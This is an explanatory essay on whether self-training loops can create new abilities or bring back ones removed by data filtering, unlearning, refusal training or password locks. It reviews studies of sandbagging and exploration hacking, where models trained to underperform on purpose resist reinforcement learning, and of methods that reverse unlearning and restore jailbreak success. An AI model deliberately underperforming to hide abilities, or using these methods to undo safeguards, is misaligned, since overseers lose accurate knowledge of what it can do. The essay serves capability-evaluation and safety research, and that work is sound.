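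Self-play seems to conflict with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which says that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about its source. The learning program AlphaZero used only the short rules of chess, yet it ended up with megabytes of knowledge about openings and tactics. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the conflict to the assumption of unlimited computing power. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out the best move from the rules, so hearing the move would tell them nothing new. A learner with limited power cannot work it out, so it gains a great deal from hearing it. Mathematics is similar, because a question already determines its answer but the answer is hard to compute.

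Finzi and colleagues measure what a limited learner can extract from data X by looking for the program P that minimises

|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

among all programs that run within a given time. The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the number of bits needed to describe the data with the program's help. They call the length of the best program the *epiplexity* of the data. It counts the structure that the learner can pick up. The second term counts whatever still looks random to it.

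One test of the idea used *cellular automata*, in which a simple rule repeatedly updates a row of on-off cells. Language models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Under rule 15, the pattern was simple, and the models soon had nothing left to learn. Under rule 30, the result looked like noise, and the models made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving as they trained. The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so computation can create material worth learning from, but it can just as easily create noise. Epiplexity doesn't indicate whether the structure a model learns is useful for a particular task.

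### Tasks a model sets for itself

Programming allows something close to self-play, because a computer can run the code. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write a short program and an input for it, and Python ran the program to get the output. Given the rest of the information, the model then had to work out the output, an input that would produce it, or the program, and Python checked its answer. The reward for setting a task was one minus the model's success rate at solving it, or zero if the model always or never solved it. This rule excludes the same two situations that harsimony had identified in Go.

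The loop used no outside problems, yet it raised the average mathematics score of one 7-billion-parameter model by 10.9 points and that of a variant specialised in code by 15.2. Both models had already read a vast amount of text in pretraining. Python checked every answer but supplied no facts about anything outside Python. An excluded programming skill is therefore easier to restore than an excluded set of facts, because the model only has to succeed occasionally and nobody involved needs to have the skill already.

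Mathematical proofs can be checked just as strictly. AI systems now find proofs that no training text contained, and proof checkers certify them, though this demonstrates search with a checker rather than retraining. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) retrained a 7-billion-parameter model in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They gave it 3,323 problems to prove in Lean, a language whose compiler checks proofs automatically. For each unsolved problem, a copy of the model wrote an easier related one for practice. After 200 rounds, the model had solved more of the problems than a 671-billion-parameter model solved in four attempts at each.

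That comparison favours the small model, which had up to 1,600 attempts at each problem over the whole run. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems is a fairer baseline. The researchers projected that adding the practice problems would raise the share of problems the model eventually solves by 7% over this baseline.

Another copy of the model scored each practice problem for relevance and clarity. When the researchers removed these scores, over 80% of the problems ended up with convoluted either-or conclusions. The researchers had refined the scoring instructions by reading generated problems and noting their flaws, so the process relied on some human judgement, although it used no human proofs.

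Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, analyse when such practice can keep working. They treat theorems as points in a network and have the problem-setter move at random between neighbouring theorems. If the network is well connected, the set of proved theorems can grow exponentially. French nouns don't form such a network, because knowing that the word for "chair" is feminine doesn't help in working out the gender of the word for "armchair".

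Most loops of this kind eventually stop helping. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran six self-training methods, including Absolute Zero, for 15 rounds on a 4-billion-parameter model. In every case, accuracy on mathematics problems rose, levelled off and then fell. They looked most closely at R-Zero, in which the model sets its own questions and treats its most common answer as the correct one:

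| Round | Solved on one attempt | Solved within eight attempts | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

Wang and colleagues estimated how much new material each round contained by fitting a small language model to one round's data and measuring how much worse it predicted the next round's. The difference reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. This timing is consistent with the loop having run out of new material, but doesn't prove it. Their own version of the method stops at that point, and adding outside problems to it raised the average mathematics score by a further 2.1 points.

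Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, reach a similar view from theory. Setting and checking a problem is often easier than solving it, so a model can generate exercises that teach it something. For example, multiplying two large primes is much easier than recovering them from their product. But a model that only reworks the information in its own weights has a finite supply, and they argue that lasting improvement requires outside sources such as documents or an interactive environment.

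### Can reasoning re-derive what a filter removed?

Whether a sufficiently capable model could rediscover what was in the filtered documents depends on how people first discovered it. Some discoveries took only reasoning. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, which show that formal systems of arithmetic leave some statements undecided, follow from logic available in books by 1913. In principle, a model trained on those books could find the proofs, and a checker could confirm them.

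With insulin, by contrast, reasoning could narrow the possibilities, but doctors still had to test extracts on patients. By 1913, physiologists knew that removing a dog's pancreas causes diabetes, and the Berlin doctor Georg Zuelzer had already tried pancreatic extracts on patients, with severe side effects. A model trained on the papers of the time might have suggested several better ways to prepare an extract, but it could not have told from the papers alone which would work in people. When a team in Toronto first injected a patient with its own extract, in January 1922, the extract was too impure. A purer one worked twelve days later.

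Researchers could test this directly by running the loop on a model trained only on old text and seeing which later discoveries it reaches. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several such models, with cut-off dates between 1875 and 1930. A modern reader who picks the most promising ideas would also pass hindsight to the model. Choosing one of a thousand candidates fifty times could supply up to about 500 bits, enough to spell out a short sentence. A fair test would therefore use a selector that relies only on computation or on knowledge from before the cut-off.

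*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calculates how much information successful action requires in a simple setting. An agent can be in n situations and has m possible actions in each. Initially, every way the environment might respond is equally likely. A fixed rule that always picks the best action then carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With ten situations and four actions, that is 20 bits, which the agent cannot get by thinking.

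The theorem does not cover language models, but it suggests a way to think about medicine. A treatment that involves ten decisions with four options each takes 20 bits to specify if existing knowledge gives no guidance. If the model can rule out half the options for each decision, 10 bits remain, and they have to come from experiments or from a person or document that already has the answer.

More computation does not remove this requirement. Finzi and colleagues hid some of the cells in a rule 30 automaton and trained a model to predict the row after four updates. The model learned to do this, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if it were trying every combination. It could also rule out some combinations using the part of the updated row it had already seen. A model that must guess an untested treatment has no such evidence. It could list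 all of the roughly one million combinations of 20 bits and still have no way to choose among them.

But the missing information may be very small. Gwern described a hypothetical Go program that isn't given the *komi*, the points that compensate the player who moves second. It could practise under both 6.5 and 7.5 points, then play at full strength as soon as a person tells it which applies. Similarly, a filtered model that can narrow the possibilities to a short list by reasoning may need only a few results from outside. Someone running the loop can provide them by testing the model's suggestions and keeping those that work, in which case the new knowledge comes from the tests.

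## Can the loop bring back what a model learned and then had suppressed?

A suppressed capability is the easiest case for the loop, because training only has to make existing knowledge easier to reach. *Sleeping Secrets* reports the most direct test so far, an experiment with memorised email addresses in six language models.

### Half-forgotten email addresses

The researchers took 3,000 addresses from the emails of the energy company Enron and derived a name from each, such as Alice Smith from alice.smith@domain.com. After a model had memorised the pairs, they trained it further on encyclopedia text that contained none of them, and its recall of the addresses fell. This was ordinary forgetting rather than the result of a safeguard meant to remove the addresses.

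Each model then went through one round of the loop. It generated addresses, and the researchers retrained it on the ones it rated most probable, without checking any of them against the real addresses. They tested recall on 100 of the original pairs:

| Model | Before | After training on random own outputs | After training on selected own outputs | After training on real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
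| GPT-2 Small | 23% | 39% | 40% | 46% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 42% | 53% | 63% | 66% |
| GPT-2 Large | 55% | 60% | 72% | 77% |
| OPT-1.3B | 21% | 23% | 30% | 70% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52% | 57% | 58% | 74% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40% | 50% | 53% | no matched run |

Recall rose by 6 to 21 percentage points. Much of the gain came simply from training on the models' own outputs, because randomly chosen outputs also helped every model on average. Selection added 0.7 to 12 points over random choice. Training on the real pairs in the last column, which belonged to other people, worked even better, and by a very large margin for OPT-1.3B.

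These gains alone don't show that the models remembered anything. Enron addresses follow patterns, so a model that practises turning names into addresses might just get better at guessing. To check, the researchers built a second version of GPT-2 Medium in the same way, except that it never saw the 100 test pairs. It got 13% of them right, presumably by guessing. When they applied the same weight changes that had raised the first model from 42% to 63%, the second model stayed at 13%.

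This is good evidence that the recovered addresses came from earlier learning. However, the researchers computed the weight changes for the first model, so the changes may have suited the second model less well for reasons unrelated to memory. Running the whole loop separately on the second model would have ruled this out.

A further control tested whether the loop works by rehearsing correct answers. The models were trained only on invented people, and none of the addresses they generated matched a test address. Recall still rose from 42% to 57% in GPT-2 Medium and from 55% to 69% in GPT-2 Large. This training therefore improved the models' access to addresses that never appeared in it.

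### Where the recovery stopped

The method failed on the random 12-character addresses. The model had recalled 95% of them before further training on other text cut this to 1%, and a round of the loop left it at 1%. Either the further training had overwritten the strings, or they were still in the weights but the loop could not recover them using the model's own outputs.

Another dataset makes the second possibility more plausible, at least for ordinary addresses. It excluded people with enron.com addresses, so the model could not rely on the most common ending. Three rounds of an earlier version of the method raised recall only from 46% to 47%, while training on real pairs raised it to 81%. Some of the larger gain may come from better guessing, but it suggests that the model still encoded many addresses that its own outputs did not help it recall.

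The opposite happened when the researchers took names and addresses from separate fields of the emails. Recall in GPT-2 Large rose from 29% to 84% in one round, compared with only 36% under random selection. About half of the selected answers were correct test addresses. The model was already producing many correct answers, and its confidence was a good enough signal for selecting them.

No model showed a sustained gain after the first round, and most declined. In GPT-2 Medium, average recall was 63% after the first round, 61% after the second and 60% after the third. The millionfold growth in the earlier calculations depended on a selector who kept favouring the same behaviour for reasons independent of the model. Here, selection relied only on the model's own confidence, which added little after the first round, as happens when a model votes on the gender of French nouns.

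The method also failed on models that had undergone deliberate unlearning. The researchers used *negative preference optimisation* (NPO), which trains a model to give the unwanted answers less probability than it originally did. GPT-2 Medium recalled 71% of the addresses after moderate unlearning and 32% after strong unlearning. After a round of the loop, it recalled 71.3% and 32%. The test covered one model and one unlearning method, and it did not include real pairs, so the results don't show whether NPO had erased the addresses or only kept them from appearing in the model's own outputs.

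### Training on text about nothing in particular

In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) let base models generate text without a prompt, then trained the models on that text without filtering it for quality or correctness. Nobody had suppressed any abilities in these models. The experiment tested whether a model has useful abilities that its normal behaviour does not fully show.

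Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, improved at reasoning, mathematics and programming, though some of the mathematics gains faded as training continued. Training it on the same amount of ordinary text from a public collection did not improve its mathematics and made its programming worse. This rules out the explanation that any extra training would have helped.

Llama-3.2-1B gained much less from the same treatment. It improved modestly on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and comprehension, where ordinary text often worked as well or better. Its mathematics did not improve, and its programming got considerably worse. Alemohammad and colleagues attribute the difference to what each model had learned in pretraining. If they are right, self-training strengthened abilities that Qwen already had but could not create the ones Llama lacked.

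They also trained the small Qwen model on text from other models. Its own text helped most, followed by text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same generation. Text from Qwen3-8B, which is larger and more capable than either, helped less, and text from Llama helped least and often did harm. Qwen text helped the Llama model no more than Llama's own text did, so Qwen text was not simply better than Llama text.

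Similarity to the test questions does not explain this ranking. When Alemohammad and colleagues split the Qwen text by its similarity to a set of school mathematics problems, the dissimilar part produced the same improvement on those problems. The text's probability under the student model does not explain the ranking either. A set of Qwen texts and a set of Llama texts were almost equally probable under the Qwen model but had very different effects on it. A looser explanation is compatibility, meaning that text from a closely related model may change the weights in directions that suit what the student has already learned. Alemohammad and colleagues did not measure those directions, and they tested only a few small student models.

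If the ranking holds more widely, anyone retraining an open-weight model would get the best such text from the model itself. However, self-training improved broad skills but reduced exact recall. In separate experiments with Pythia, a family of models whose training data is public, the researchers gave each model the openings of 40,000 passages from that data and counted how many it continued word for word. For ordinary text, self-training cut the count from about 540 to 34 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, while its scores on reasoning tests rose slightly. For code, the count fell by about half.

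This is consistent with the email experiment, where the model trained on answers to questions like those in the test and so practised recalling addresses from names. Training on text about no particular topic gives the model no practice at recalling a given passage, and it shifts probability towards what the model is already most likely to write.

### News facts that came back after unlearning

In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (Klochkov, 2025), a model regained facts after training on unrelated data. Klochkov started with a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained on recent BBC news articles. After using unlearning to remove half-remembered and fully memorised content from one set of those articles, Klochkov trained the model on a general collection of synthetic instructions and answers. This collection was unlikely to contain the news in question,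 but the model had not generated it, so the experiment did not test the full loop.

| | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After unrelated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the removed articles | 64.2 | 40.2 | 58.1 |
| Word-for-word continuation of the articles | 56.3 | 12.3 | 14.3 |
| General knowledge test | 40.0 | 33.2 | 40.8 |

The first two rows measure how closely the model's wording matches the correct text, and the third shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. The unrelated training restored about three-quarters of the score the model had lost on questions about the removed articles.

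Part of this recovery happened because the new training repaired the model's general ability to answer questions, which unlearning had damaged. But a model that had never seen the removed articles scored only 33.1 on the same questions, well below the retrained model's 58.1. General ability therefore can't explain the whole recovery, and Klochkov concludes that the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

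The wording of the articles did not come back with the facts. This fits the Pythia result and the failure to recover random email addresses. In all three cases, the model had to reproduce an exact string, and training on data without that string did not bring it back. A dangerous capability may return easily if it relies on a general skill or well-connected facts, but may not if it relies on a long sequence of arbitrary symbols.

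### Skills hidden behind a password

In an older line of work, researchers hide a skill on purpose so that they know exactly what to look for. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained capable models to imitate a much weaker model unless the request contained a password. The models showed their full ability when given the password, so it was still there. The researchers then tried to bring it out without the password.

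One of their methods was the basic generate-select-retrain loop, run for 50 rounds with a scoring program as the selector. It restored most of the hidden skill at writing code and explaining mistakes in code. A form of reinforcement learning that compares pairs of attempts did about as well.

Neither method worked reliably on competition mathematics. The locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never produces a correct solution, so the scoring program had very little to select. When the researchers locked a model into producing random tokens, the loop never got started. The hidden skill was intact in every case, so the difference was how often the locked model produced a correct attempt. If correct attempts are too rare, the loop can't recover a capability even when it is fully present in the weights.

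A few good examples from outside the loop get around this problem. For tasks with long answers, a single correct demonstration often restored most of the skill. Training on correct answers in one locked area also restored performance in others, even when each area had its own password. But demonstrations in an area that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the rest.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a much larger model. The researchers trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to sandbag, or perform below their true ability, on certain tests. Training on one correct answer from the relevant test restored full performance in all of them. Neither training on tests where the models were already doing their best nor training them to stop refusing requests had this effect. The researchers warn that password-locked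 models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for other reasons.

That warning has since proved justified for reinforcement learning. In *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), reasoning models trained to follow strategies for deliberately underperforming resisted reinforcement learning on their own attempts, but fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored their skill. The 2024 models had imitated a weak model that made real attempts at the problem and occasionally succeeded. If a model avoids making good attempts, the selector has none to reward.

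Greenblatt and colleagues had anticipated this problem, noting that their locked models may have given the loop an unusually good start because the weak model had learned from the strong model's answers. Refusal training could cause a similar problem in practice, because a model that gives the same refusal to every request in some area produces no attempts to choose between. Most real models, however, refuse less consistently.

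### Why suppression is reversible

These results make sense if suppression mostly changes how a model retrieves what it knows. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, looked for this inside two 7-billion-parameter models. Each layer of such a model contains a component that researchers often describe as a memory. For a given input, it calculates

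output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

The vectors v₁ to vₙ are part of the weights and are thought to hold facts. The coefficients m₁ to mₙ depend on the input and set how strongly each vector contributes. Unlearning could work by changing the vectors, which would alter the stored knowledge, or by changing the coefficients, which would leave the knowledge in place but unused.

The researchers made each model unlearn ten well-known concepts, then restored one part at a time from the original model. They scored each repair from 0, for no improvement, to 1, for predictions that matched the original's. Restoring the original vectors scored below 0.001. Restoring the coefficients in only the last two or three layers scored 0.8 or more, and also restoring the model's attention, which moves information between words, raised the score above 0.9.

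The high scores are partly a result of the test's design. The last layers are close to the output, so copying the original model's activity there was bound to make the predictions more like the original's. The near-zero score is more informative, because putting the old vectors back should have made some difference if unlearning had removed facts from them. Hong and colleagues tested two unlearning methods, both based on fine-tuning, and other methods may work differently.

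A toy calculation shows why this kind of change takes little training to undo. Suppose a model gives the right answer to question i a score of c · sᵢ, where sᵢ is how well it learned that fact and c is how strongly it uses this part of its memory. The value of c is the same for every fact. Each of 1,000 wrong answers has a score of 0. With sᵢ = 10 and c = 1, the softmax formula gives the right answer a probability of 96%. Halving c reduces this to 13%, so the model seems to have forgotten nearly everything, although no sᵢ has changed. Training that raises c to 0.8 brings the probability back to 75% for every fact, including those absent from the training. For a fact the model never learned, sᵢ is 0, and the probability stays at 0.1% whatever the value of c.

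This would explain why the same update helped a model that had seen the test addresses but not one that hadn't. It also fits the random-string results if further training had weakened each sᵢ separately, because raising c can't reverse that.

The email experiment offers a more direct measurement. Let g_T be the direction in which the weights would have to change to make the test addresses less probable, and g_S the same for the addresses used in training. A small training step of size η then changes the model's average error on the test addresses by roughly

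−η · (g_T · g_S)

The error falls when the two directions agree, even if the two sets of addresses have nothing in common. The researchers compared the directions afterwards using the correct addresses, which the loop never had. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, real pairs scored 0.81. Generated addresses scored 0.63 when an earlier selection method picked them and 0.03 when chosen at random. Alemohammad and colleagues proposed, but did not test, the theory that compatible text moves the weights in a useful direction. These results give it some support, though only in one model.

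Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) provide direct evidence of a shared control in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. In eleven password-locked models, they recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance by adjusting a narrow part of the models' internal activity, without retraining. When they made the adjustment gradually in one model, its accuracy stayed low, then rose steeply once the adjustment passed a threshold. The lock worked like a gate that blocked the skill without damaging it. A control found with one set of questions also worked on others, but it did not carry over between models that had learned to hide their ability in different ways.

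### Does stronger unlearning resist?

These experiments may have used weak forms of suppression, and a developer who tried harder might be able to remove a capability for good. The NPO result supports this to some extent, since a round of the loop recovered nothing that NPO had suppressed. Le and colleagues' method also failed on models treated with *circuit-breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its own internal activity whenever a forbidden topic comes up. Their fixed adjustments could not undo the scrambling because later layers scrambled the activity again. But each result shows resistance to only one method of recovery, and retraining on good examples is a stronger test than either method.

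More aggressive unlearning can also harm a model's general performance. Klochkov ran the same unlearning method for longer, until the model knew less about the removed articles than a model that had never read them. Its score on the general knowledge test fell from 40% to 19.5%, below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) went further and tried to make a model forget everything except one subject, such as medicine. They trained it on medical instructions while pushing its predictions on text it had generated itself towards complete randomness. The model's own text worked better than encyclopedia articles or a large general text collection, which again suggests that training on a model's outputs is a good way to strengthen or weaken what it has learned.

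The method worked very well at first as a defence against harmful requests. One small Llama model had given unsafe answers to about half of the requests that used tricks to get around its refusals. After treatment almost none of these requests succeeded, but the model also lost most of its ability outside medicine. A 7-billion-parameter model treated the same way went from solving 71% of a set of school mathematics problems to solving 0.4%.

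Even this did not last when Sasaki and colleagues briefly fine-tuned a treated model on a small set of ordinary instructions, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose to about 40%. They conclude that the harmful capabilities were "suppressed rather than fully erased". They counted unsafe answers without checking whether the answers were accurate, so the result shows that the model answered harmful requests again, but not how much dangerous knowledge it had kept.

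The timing of the suppression may matter more than its strength. Greenblatt and colleagues compared very small models that had learned a set of functions before being locked with models that were locked from the start of training. Both groups had learned the hidden functions, because the training data contained correct answers alongside the password. Every model was eventually unlocked, but those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data, though still a small amount.

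## Does self-training add abilities or bring out existing ones?

A suppressed capability can come back because the knowledge behind it is still in the weights. If the model never learned the capability, self-training would have to create it. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether it ever does, mostly using mathematics and programming, where a checker is easy to build. Much of the evidence suggests that ordinary training sharpens abilities the model already has. The clearest cases of new abilities come from models that already had the component skills and received credit for partial progress.

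### Reinforcement learning as a fast loop

*STaR* (2022) was an early version of the loop for reasoning problems. A model wrote out its reasoning for many problems. Where it got the answer wrong, the researchers gave it the right one and asked for reasoning that led there. They then fine-tuned the model on the solutions that reached the right answer, with or without that help, and repeated the process. The model had to perform above chance for the first round to work, and GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions were also a problem, because poor reasoning often reaches the right answer by luck. A simpler method, ReST-EM (Google DeepMind, 2023), sampled many solutions, kept those that passed a check, and restarted each round of fine-tuning from the original model.

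Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards does nearly the same thing in much smaller steps. Let P be the model's chance of answering a question correctly, and let r(y) be 1 for a correct answer y and 0 for a wrong one. The direction that raises P fastest is

∇P = Σ p(y) · r(y) · ∇ log p(y)

Wrong answers add nothing to the sum because their reward is zero. The remaining terms give the average update from sampling answers, keeping the correct ones and training on them, so a single small step of reinforcement learning is a small round of the loop.

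In practice, most of the experiments below use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) or something close to it. GRPO draws a group of answers to the same question and gives each one the weight

(its reward − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one answer in 16 is correct, it gets a weight of about +3.9 and each wrong answer gets about −0.26. Training therefore makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Subtracting the average doesn't change the direction of the update on average, for the same reason that training on unselected outputs doesn't, but it makes individual steps less noisy. If all 16 answers are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

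The other difference is how often the model changes. The plain loop collects a large dataset from a fixed model before retraining it. Reinforcement learning usually updates the model after a few hundred answers, then uses the updated model to generate the next batch. A run of several hundred steps is like several hundred small rounds, so a success that first appears at step 50 can affect all later training.

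### When the base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested several models on mathematics, programming and questions about images, before and after this kind of training. They reasoned that if training adds abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than the original, however many attempts each gets.

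The trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then solved more when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. Six reinforcement-learning methods gave similar results. With every method, the share of problems the trained model solved on its first attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the share the original model could solve within 256.

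Training can make a model lose the ability to solve problems it rarely solves, because sampling often misses the rare successes. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains no success 72% of the time, and in those cases the problem contributes nothing to the update. Training on easier problems changes the same weights and can make the rare solution rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a way of protecting such problems in one family of models, and most of the benefit came from preserving the model's ability to solve them. Similarly, training a filtered model on other subjects may erase any remaining trace of the excluded subject.

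High pass@k scores can also come from guessing. On AIME, an American school competition where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing would find the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The original model had at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 primary-school arithmetic problems, and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. These samples are small, but the programming results support the finding, since a program is very unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck.

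Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the original model already contained all the reasoning that the trained model used. Their main evidence is *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a model finds a text on average per token:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(token))

T is the number of tokens. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the original model, so they looked like things it would write anyway. But the comparison used only two problems, and perplexity averages over tokens, so it can stay low even when a crucial step is very unlikely. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one idea that the original model would write only once in 10,000 attempts. That idea raises the solution's perplexity by less than 1%.

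Other comparisons point the same way, with different degrees of strength. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, found that more questions lost their only verified solutions during training than gained a first one. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, picked out 29 arithmetic problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. They then sampled the original model repeatedly on those problems:

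| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 solved by the original model | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The original model could solve every one of these problems. They counted as "wrong before training" only because the model got them wrong when it chose its most likely token at each step, so they were never very hard for it.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run with Qwen3-14B in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Verma concludes that the training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve but did not enable it to solve new ones, and cancelled a longer run as a result. But the test had only 30 problems, so the fall in pass@64 was from 20 solved problems to 19, which could easily be chance. The result is better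 evidence that the run did not greatly expand the range of problems the model could solve than that it reduced that range.

Some of the apparent improvement comes from better formatting rather than better reasoning. In another model, Du and colleagues counted an answer as strictly correct only if it was right and had the expected formatting. A short training run raised strict accuracy from 5% to 17.5%, but accuracy regardless of format changed much less. They got a similar rise in strict accuracy without training by strengthening a few patterns in the original model's internal activity, most of them linked to formatting. Accuracy regardless of format rose clearly, from 30% to 40.8%, only after 2,000 further training steps.

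If self-training usually brings out existing abilities, refusal training is vulnerable to it, and so is unlearning that leaves occasional correct answers. A checker can find those answers, and training can make them common. A model trained on filtered data that never answers correctly is much safer from ordinary pass-or-fail training, because there are no correct answers to reward. Anyone testing such a model also needs to distinguish a recovered ability from a newly learned answer format.

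A model can still learn to solve new problems while its pass@256 falls. If it gains four problems and loses ten, the total falls by six, which hides the four gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed only the problems that the original model had failed to solve, and some of them became solvable during training. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the original model's, whereas training on easier problems could lower it. But eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that solves it 1% of the time would still fail all eight attempts 92% of the time.

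### Rewards that carry no information

Surprisingly, training with random rewards can improve a model's score, which is evidence that self-training brings out existing abilities. In an experiment by Shao and colleagues, reviewed in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

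As with the coin-toss rewards that Mao and colleagues gave OLMo-2, the improvement must have come from something the model already had, but researchers disagree about what. One explanation is *clipping*, a common safeguard that stops training from multiplying a token's probability by more than, say, 1.2 in one update. A token with a probability of 2% can then rise only to 2.4%, while one at 80% can rise to 96%. The effects of random rewards no longer cancel out, and the model drifts towards what it already tends to do. For Qwen, that includes solving mathematics problems by writing something like computer code, which works well.

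A second explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that uninformative rewards make Qwen more likely to retrieve stored answers instead of working them out.

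Neither clipping nor memorisation seems to be a complete explanation. *Checking the Checkers* also cites work that found the clipping effect too small to matter and reported gains in models outside the Qwen family. Memorised answers cannot explain the OLMo-2 gains, because Mao and colleagues used newly generated problems. They also found that, although neither kind of reward helped the early versions, models at an intermediate stage benefited from correct rewards but hardly at all from random ones. These models may have learned the relevant skills without yet being able to use them easily.

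The person running a self-training loop may not need to know the subject to restore a suppressed capability. If the model is in the right state, almost any training that strengthens its existing habits can help. A model that never learned the subject would be more like the early versions of OLMo-2, and random rewards should not improve its performance.

The Qwen results also make other experiments harder to interpret. Many studies on both sides use Qwen models, and nobody outside the developer knows exactly what their pretraining data contained. When one of these models begins to solve a problem, it could have worked out a new solution or retrieved one from that data. Experiments with fully known training data can distinguish between these explanations.

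### Two attempts against sixteen

In March 2026, the research group at the software company Databricks reported an apparent direct counterexample. *KARL* (2026) describes a model trained to search collections of documents and answer questions from what it finds. The process was close to the plain loop. The model made eight attempts at each question, and the researchers discarded questions where the attempts were all correct or all incorrect, trained on the rest, and started another round. The questions were also synthetic, although the researchers used an OpenAI model to remove faulty ones.

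One version learned to write reports from biomedical abstracts, and its average score rose from 66 to 85 over three rounds. On average, the best of two reports it wrote scored higher than the best of sixteen from the original model. It outperformed the original at every number of attempts tested, which we would not expect from sharpening alone.

The figures don't quite support the researchers' claim that the trained model solved problems in two attempts that the original model could not solve in sixteen. They are averages of graded scores, so the trained model could have scored higher by writing somewhat better reports on questions that both models could handle. Sixteen attempts is also few, since Yue and colleagues often saw the original model catch up only after tens or hundreds.

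A second version answered questions that required piecing together clues from many web pages. Of the questions that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts, the trained model solved 37.2% at least once. Whether these were new abilities depends on how often a model fails every attempt at something it can sometimes do:

| True success rate | Fails all 16 | Fails all 64 | Fails all 128 | Fails all 1,024 |
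|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 4% | 0.1% | nearly 0% |
| 1% | 85% | 53% | 28% | 0.003% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 88% | 36% |

If the original model had a 3% chance of answering each of those questions, another 16 attempts would have produced a correct answer to 39% of them. Its real chances probably varied from question to question, and many may have been zero. But without a second set of attempts from the original model, we can't tell how much of the 37.2% came from the training.

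The evidence is clearer that the training improved *how* the model searched. The original model often reached its 200-step limit before giving an answer. After one round of training, a typical attempt at the web questions took 20 steps, down from 50. The trained model was also better at summarising its notes when they became too long. When it did only the summarising and the original model still did the searching, accuracy rose from 44% to 54%.

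The facts in KARL's answers came from the documents, so the experiment doesn't show a model producing missing knowledge on its own. But it matters for data filtering because EleutherAI's filtered models could use relevant text placed in their prompts, and KARL suggests that self-training can make a model much better at finding such text itself. Filtering a subject out of the training data doesn't prevent a model with a good search tool from finding and using information about it.

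### Training an unfinished model

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) avoided some of the uncertainty about pretraining by training their own 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics. They saved copies of the model during pretraining and tried reinforcement learning on each.

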